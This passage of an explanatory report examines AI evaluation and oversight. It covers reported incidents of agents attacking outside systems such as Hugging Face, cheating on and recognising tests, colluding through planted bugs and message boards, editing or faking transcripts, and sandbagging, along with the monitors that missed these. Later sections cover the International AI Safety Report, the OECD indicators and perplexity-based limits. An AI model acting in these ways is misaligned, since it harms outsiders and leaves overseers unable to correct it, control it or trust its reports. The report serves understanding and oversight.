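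METR's four-company report, published in May, gave better warning. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish them, which fits what happened at OpenAI and AISI two months later. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* adds that the report discussed the risk of collusion, in which one agent plants bugs for others to exploit.

METR judged that agents could start only "small" rogue deployments. An attack by 700 agents has since made that judgement look dated, although it was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the runs and activity dropped once many of them ended on 12 July. METR had also predicted that rogue deployments would become more robust within months.

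METR also found that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation. The attack is consistent with this, since OpenAI traced the activity to Hugging Face within a day of a security alert on 19 July. But the investigation started late. Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July still did not know about the message board.

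Neither snapshot could have covered everything. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack in May and June, after METR's assessment window had closed. Anthropic's January case happened before the window, but the company discovered it only in August, so METR could not have learned of it in the spring.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* contained the most specific warning. It was published on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests. It describes a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. AISI strengthened its systems but left internet access open in the tests where the July incident happened. It later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable.

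Even specialists had not expected an attack like the one on Hugging Face. One of the three outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about being surprised by it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AISI reports on its blog that, in one of its experiments from April, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the name of the organisation, who was operating it and when some of the research had taken place.

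The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The rate of bad behaviour that testers measure is then

measured rate = a × T + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, T is its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and R is its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose that T is 2% and R is 10%. If the model recognises the test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is 8.4%. If the next model recognises it in 80% of runs, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, although T and R are the same. Control would appear to have improved by more than half just because models had become better at spotting tests.

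Anthropic's incidents show that the bias can also go the other way. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, according to Anthropic's assessment. The company first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed, but later decided that they did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

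Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If they would hold back on a real network, 30% overestimates the rate there, but the rate could be similar if the statement is an excuse, as it may have been for Mythos 5.

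The fall from 80% to 30% is better established than either figure, because all three models were tested in the same simulation and the newer two also did best on a separate test of biased reasoning. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks like those seen in July more often than earlier OpenAI models did, again in simulations. The fall therefore does not mean that agents in general are improving.

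Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but a test modelled on a known incident can lose its value if developers train on similar cases. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* quotes Anthropic on an earlier example, in which training on prompts much like those in a blackmail test reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve the model's results on a broader assessment it had not trained for. Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the blackmail test, which did not cover inventing a tip for the police.

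### How cheating changes a score

AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In its July study, a language model read the full record of each run in AISI's cyber tests and flagged attempts to cheat. Every model tested made some, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
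|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6 points. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train their models. All the rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

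A successful cheat makes a capability score too high. Suppose a model can honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks and tries to cheat on 12 of the others. If the testers catch 11 of the 12 attempts, it scores 51. Its successor has the same honest ability and cheats just as often, but hides it better. The testers miss six attempts, so it scores 56. The series shows a gain of five points even though the skill being tested hasn't changed. AISI warns that the harm from cheating can grow in this way even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

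AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. This review is a useful safeguard, but it can miss cheating. Asking the models does not solve the problem either, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and it can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic's new reasoning monitors, run over the company's own incidents, missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. AISI's 2025 check for sandbagging also relied on what models wrote.

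Sandbagging does the opposite and makes a capability score too low. If both happen in the same series, they could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel by the same amount in each edition.

Agents that share information also make test results less reliable, because testers normally treat repeated runs as independent. In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, but some of those runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one did. If agents share solutions in the same way, their scores will be too high and the usual error bars will be too narrow.

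### The break in the series

The incidents also interrupted the measurements. On 28 July, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests but was running them again by November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. OpenAI has also restricted internet access and isolated its test environments more strictly.

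Later results therefore come from different conditions, and the changes do not all push scores in the same direction:

| Change | Likely effect on later results |
|---|---|
| Less internet access | Lower scores, because agents can't download tools or look up answers |
| Repairing or removing impossible tasks | Higher scores |
| Stopping runs that go out of bounds | Lower scores if stopped runs count as failures, and milder incidents |

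The second effect can be large. If a model solves 350 of the 898 tasks in the test OpenAI was using, it scores 39%. Without the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, the same model would score 50%. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard, so removing them all would also make the test saturate sooner.

The third change affects measures of control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes testing safer, but nobody sees how far the model would have gone, so a fall in serious incidents after August could come from the blocking alone.

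Several testers changed their test conditions within a few months of each other, so the trends in their results could all shift at about the same time. Readers might take that agreement as confirmation that AI itself had changed. Testers could check this with a bridge study, which runs the same models under the old and new conditions, but the old conditions are no longer safe for the most capable agents. They could test weaker models instead, but would then have to extrapolate to the strongest ones. They cannot use the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has quarantined its weights.

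### What a count of incidents can show

An incident, like a success on a capability test, is good evidence that something can happen. A single incident refutes the claim that agents never attack outsiders to finish a task. Estimating how often they do requires the number of attacks and the total number of runs, and both are hard to determine.

The count depends on the unit:

| Event | Broad unit | Narrow unit |
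|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 attack | about 700 agents |
| AISI's cyber testing | 1 security incident | 19 actions |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | 4 incidents | 7 runs |

The total is six in the broad units and more than 700 in the narrow ones.

The number of known incidents also rises when people look harder. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth later turned up in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is so low partly because most of those transcripts came from work where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. The case found last was the oldest, so a chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a summer rise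 that is partly due to the search.

The count also rises with use, and companies rarely publish how many runs they make, so outsiders can't work out a rate per run.

Public databases also depend on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classifies news reports of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), concerns people who gained access to a restricted model through a contractor. This was a security failure, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves, so including it in a count of agents' actions would mix two different risks.

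Companies that search for incidents and publish them can look worse than companies that do neither. The models in the incidents described here came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The practices that earn high grades may not prevent such incidents. These two companies may also appear here because they run more capable agents and disclose more about them.

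Snapshots have an advantage over incidents because testers choose the tasks and know how many runs they made. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and Anthropic says that building tests that give "a representative snapshot of an AI system's behavior during deployment" is an open research problem. The incidents are not representative either, because most happened in cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off and agents instructed to hack something.

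The same model can behave very differently in different settings. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in the company's own incidents, but in AISI's tests, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it.

Agents can also falsify the records that investigators rely on. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the Hugging Face attack contained faked entries. Those it found were small trials meant to fool an automated scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

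The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training caused the behaviour. METR's investigation at OpenAI answered only the first of these questions, and only partly. The agreed scope excluded the causes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so the findings are a poor basis for predicting how often other agents would do the same.

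## The International AI Safety Report and the OECD indicators, written for governments

The International AI Safety Report and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators both turn test results into statements that governments can use. The report reviews the evidence at length in prose, while the indicators reduce it to nine ratings from 1 to 5.

### How experts write the Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, with 96 contributing experts, came out in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100, came out in February 2026.

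More than 30 writers summarise published research for the International AI Safety Report, and they run no tests of their own. Outside specialists review the early drafts. An advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a combined draft. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. The report does not recommend policies.

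Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one panel member for the second edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official for the first panel but is not among the 29 countries. American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, still reviewed the draft.

Bengio also supports the campaign to slow AI development, so a sceptic might suspect bias. The main protections against this are the number of contributors, the company reviewers and the rule against recommending policy, but the chair can still influence which evidence gets the most space.

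A review also repeats other people's measurements. The Safety Report takes its figures for the length of software tasks from METR and a chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI. If a minister finds the same trend in the Safety Report and on METR's graph, both come from the same measurement.

### The same questions a year apart

Here is how the two editions answer three questions:

| Question | January 2025 | February 2026 |
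|---|---|---|
| Can AI escape human control? | Existing systems cannot | Current systems cannot, but they are improving in relevant areas |
| How long a software task can AI agents reliably complete? | Under 10 minutes (figure from the 2026 edition) | About half an hour |
| How fast will AI improve? | The pace may stay high or even accelerate (chair's note) | It could slow, continue or accelerate, and experts do not agree which |

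The answer on control hardly changed, although AISI's tests had shown models becoming much better at skills such as copying themselves. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show this progress until it changes from "no" to "yes". The evidence for a "no" has also become weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not refute the verdict. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, but activity in that attack dropped once many of the runs ended.

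The answers on software tasks are easier to compare because both figures come from the same edition. "Reliably" appears to mean an 80% success rate, for which Bengio and colleagues give 25 minutes elsewhere in the report. For a 50% success rate, they give just over two hours.

They also projected that, if the trend continued, AI would be able to complete well-specified software tasks of several days by 2030. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best models could already complete tasks of about a working week with 50% success. The usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. The projection has therefore not clearly come true, but it now looks less than four years away.

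### Why the report needed interim updates

Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach. He added a note to the report saying that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

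Later in 2025 the team published the first "Key Update", a shorter report between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that a single annual report was too slow. They gave these changes:

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | First Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% |
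| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | about 75% | 85% |
| Reproducing real software vulnerabilities in one attempt | under 10% | almost 30% |
| Length of software task at 50% success | about 40 minutes | over two hours |

These figures come from the same test at both dates, so they are easier to compare than the general statements in the full editions. The article also reports success rates below 40% on simulated customer service but gives no earlier figure, so readers can't tell whether AI was improving at this task.

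Updates shorten the delay but do not eliminate it. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and by the time it came out, METR's figure for the best model had risen from two hours to more than five.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI performs on tests before release and how useful or risky it turns out to be in the real world. They say the gap exists because many tests are outdated or cover only narrow tasks, and because some models have trained on the test questions. Most developers do not track or disclose whether this has happened.

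Tests also leave out parts of the job. In one cited study, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster.

These examples suggest that test scores overstate how useful AI is, but tests can also understate its risks. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. It may also become more capable after the test, because reasoning models do better with more computing power for each answer. A government that treats benchmark scores as exaggerated should therefore not assume that tests for dangerous capabilities also overstate what a model can do.

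Performance also varies by country. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The Ethiopian government would learn little from the best score on an English-language test about how well AI would serve its citizens.

### Acting before or after the evidence

The report's other main idea is the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues recommend neither.

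Which mistake is worse depends on the case. Suppose a rule costs £1 billion a year and prevents a harm of £20 billion. The rule is worth having if the harm would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of happening each year, but existing studies are compatible with anything from 1% to 20%. A better study will take a year.

| True yearly chance of harm | Mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Adopting the rule now | £0.8 billion |
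| 20% | Waiting a year | £3 billion |

In this case, waiting by mistake costs more than adopting the rule by mistake. But if the rule stays in force for ten years whatever the study finds, adopting it by mistake loses £8 billion. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would avoid most of that loss.

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra protections because of the information the models could provide about biological and other weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk. They chose to act early, although a company can relax a safeguard more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

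Another way to handle the dilemma is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Nobody then has to act before there is evidence. This works only if the tests detect that level in time, which the evaluation gap makes uncertain.

### What "most experts agree" leaves open

The second edition includes a table of tasks that "most experts agree" AI can or cannot perform. The table lists carrying out a multi-day project independently as a task AI cannot perform. But METR's assessment of four companies, which began the same month, found that agents could do this in software if progress was easy to check. Both statements can be true because progress on many projects is hard to check, but someone who read only the table would underestimate AI in software.

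The phrase also does not show how much experts disagree, because "most" could mean 55% of them or 95%. This vagueness was not needed to secure unanimity, since the writers have full discretion and contributors to the first edition openly said they still disagreed on several questions.

The second edition partly meets this objection by adding forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Later editions can check a numerical forecast against what happened, which is hard to do with a claim that an outcome is "plausible".

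### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a beta version of its indicators in June 2025. It also runs PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, and the team behind the indicators hopes they will lead to "a PISA for AI", according to *From PISA to AI*.

Each indicator is a scale with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD rated the best systems of November 2024:

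| Scale | Level | Examples of systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's AIBO robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
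| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots |

No single system has all these abilities. The level 3 rating for creativity was based on AlphaZero, from 2017, while language models were typically at level 2. As with AISI's best-so-far lines, a user can't assume that any one product reaches the levels in the table.

A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The group used existing tests, competitions and studies of individual systems. It relied more on judgement for social interaction and creativity, which have few good tests.

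The rule for assigning a level is not entirely consistent. In one chapter, a system must reliably show "most aspects" of a level, while in another, AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" up to that level. The experts rated language models at level 3 because the models met most of that level's description, even though they invented facts and reasoned poorly. Under a strict reading of "all", the models would have stayed at level 2.

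The design of the scales explains why every rating is a 2 or a 3. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved at the upper ones, so the best systems were bound to be rated near the middle. The OECD acknowledges this and adds that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

### Reading the problem-solving scale

On the problem-solving scale, the levels depend largely on how much of the problem someone has already set out for the AI. The hospital examples below are invented, and the descriptions shorten those of the OECD:

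| Level | How the problem reaches the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In precise, formal terms | Fit 40 operations into six theatres, given the length of each |
| 2 | In the usual concepts of a field | Predict how a drug's concentration changes after a dose |
| 3 | In everyday language | Work out from a patient's own account when the next tablet is due |
| 4 | Unstated, within a complex social setting | Notice that two wards are each waiting for the other to act |
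| 5 | Unstructured, and tangled up with other problems | Cut waiting times without breaking employment law or losing staff |

The rating of 2 was based on planning and checking software, which follows explicit rules and outperforms people in narrow fields such as logistics. Language models could process problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but were so unreliable that the experts rated them at about level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve.

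A hospital manager reading the scale in 2025 could conclude that software was ready to help with a well-defined timetable but not to work out why patients were waiting. The manager could not tell from the rating of 2 whether a chatbot could do the timetable, because that rating describes a different kind of software.

Language models soon improved. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Bengio and colleagues. But if the OECD responded by raising language models from level 1 to level 2, the published rating would not change, because planning software is already at level 2. The rating would therefore not show a major improvement in the systems most people use.

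### What coarse levels gain and lose

The five broad levels make it easy to compare AI's abilities from one year to the next. The OECD argues that human abilities change little, so the scales should stay useful as AI improves. Unlike most benchmarks, the scales will not saturate until AI matches people in everything. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on every scale could define human-level general intelligence.

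However, the ratings are slow to register change. If AI takes four years to climb one level, three out of four yearly editions will show no progress, and a panel that misjudges a rating by one level would be wrong by four years. The OECD could reduce the problem by publishing how close each system is to the next level, as it did when it described language models as only just at level 3 in language.

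The scales are also sometimes inconsistent about the order in which AI will overcome its weaknesses. On the knowledge scale, AI stops inventing facts at level 5, but on the metacognition scale it can evaluate its own knowledge, a related ability, at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales, though any change to the descriptions would make old and new ratings harder to compare.

The OECD planned its first update for early 2026 but does not appear to have published new ratings by early December. The 2025 ratings, now two years old, left out the more advanced reasoning models, such as o3, and the agents released that year.

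In May 2026 the OECD instead published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a new use of the scales that compares the levels AI has reached with those each occupation requires. A smaller gap means AI is closer to being able to do the work. Office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production and by food preparation and serving, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD stresses that the measure is not a forecast of job losses.

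The total gap can mislead if one missing ability is enough to prevent automation. Suppose a kitchen job requires level 3 in manipulation and no more than level 2 in anything else. If AI is at level 2 in manipulation, the total gap is only 1, but AI still can't handle the food in a busy kitchen. Adding up the gaps also treats one level in vision as equal to one level in language, even though the OECD defined each scale's levels separately.

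### The UN panel and the choice of risks

The first edition of the Safety Report had 13 sections on particular risks, and the second has eight. Bengio and colleagues dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. A government that wants to know whether bias has become worse since January 2025 will not find a comparable assessment in the second edition.

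Bengio and colleagues reply that a review is most useful at the frontier, where the science is most uncertain. They also intend the report to complement the work of a new UN panel on AI.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence but do not regulate, according to the United Nations' *AI explained*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its themes include human rights, democracy and child safety, as UN News (2026) reported. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

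The UN panel and the Safety Report are not fully independent. Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. If the panel and the report reach the same conclusion, this is weaker confirmation than it would be from groups with different leaders.

At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". This political answer to the evidence dilemma came from him rather than the panel because the panel has a strictly scientific mandate.

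The Safety Report's narrower scope matters to legislators. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The Safety Report had stopped covering bias and privacy in depth seven months earlier.

### What legislators used in 2026

Governments can publicise or cite a report without basing any decision on it. Australia's industry department, for instance, presents the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues on its website and names the Australian on the panel. The paper *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both the Safety Report and the UN panel in a note. Showing that a report influenced a decision requires some sign that the decision would otherwise have been different, such as a bill that changed after publication or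 a minister who gave the report as a reason.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing and to make companies report incidents.

The committee warns that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". The UN panel had given much the same warning in July, concluding that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). The similarity does not show that the panel influenced the committee, because the committee's footnote for its warning cites answers from its own witnesses, and both bodies could have drawn the same conclusion from the same events.

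The committee was more explicit about what prompted its inquiry, citing whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials in the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October and ordered its report to be printed four weeks later. The report also refers to AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. The Safety Report's latest full edition came out before most of these incidents became known, so it could not have informed the committee about them.

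The committee cites the OECD in its opening chapter, but for an economic estimate rather than the capability indicators. The OECD estimates that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The committee converts this to up to £38 billion a year in extra output, which corresponds to the top of the range. The bottom would give about £12 billion. Legislators weighing economic growth can use an amount in pounds more readily than a rating of 3 for language.

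AISI probably influenced the committee more than either document did, though more through the conditions it works under than through its test results. Its representatives gave evidence alongside government officials, and the committee calls its work "invaluable". But AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee points out that this does not guarantee access to new models before release. The committee recommends closing this gap and the one in incident reporting. If the government agrees, AISI could test models whose developers would rather not take part.

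## The perplexity proposal of November 2026, which would turn a measurement into a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use a regular measurement to decide when to stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

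Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

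They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published OpenAI's scores and called for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

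The proposal therefore ties a limit on capability to a condition about control, and the condition is vaguer than the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. In a comment there, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### How perplexity is calculated

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each and average the results:

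log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive words. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* describes perplexity this way. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

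Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is also called loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the last column follows from the formula:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
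| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's series of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

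### Why perplexity appeals as a repeated measure

Perplexity is cheap to measure. Any text that a model has not seen can serve as a test, because the text already contains the words the model has to predict. METR's time horizon costs more to measure, because METR has to design tasks and pay professionals to do them.

The score is also continuous, and it registers small improvements because every token contributes to it. On AISI's Zero Energy range, by contrast, results went from no successes with one model to all successes with the next. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

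A perplexity limit also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because it registers gains from better training methods. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A computing limit based on those outside estimates might have missed these models.

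It is much less clear what a given score means in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Log-perplexity also has an unknown floor above zero, because part of any text is unpredictable.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that a better score doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident, and the other is right 80% of the time and always 75% confident. The first has a perplexity of 2.0 and the second 1.7, so the less accurate model gets the better (lower) score, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

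### What a fair comparison would need

Every model has to predict the same text, which must not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase. This keeps the text out of other developers' training data, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

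Newer models may also train more on code, in which case a test made of code would exaggerate their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three correlated strongly, so the choice of text seems less important, at least for those models.

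The unit matters more. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and a model that uses more tokens per word gets a lower perplexity per token for the same skill. Here is an invented case in which two models give a 100-word passage exactly the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 108:

| Model | Tokens | Log-perplexity per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 120 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
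| Plover | 180 | 0.60 | 1.08 |

Plover would break a limit of 0.70 per token and Heron would be well within it, although they predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's post, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by words or characters removes the difference. OpenAI's own curve may need the same correction, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not account for this change.

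A limit would also need a rule for models that companies train further. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to overfeed.news, step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity either. The rule would have to specify where pretraining ends and whether a company must measure again if it later trains an old model on more text.

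### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

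The first is that it misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit has to control the most a model can do, but according to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates only the least it can do.

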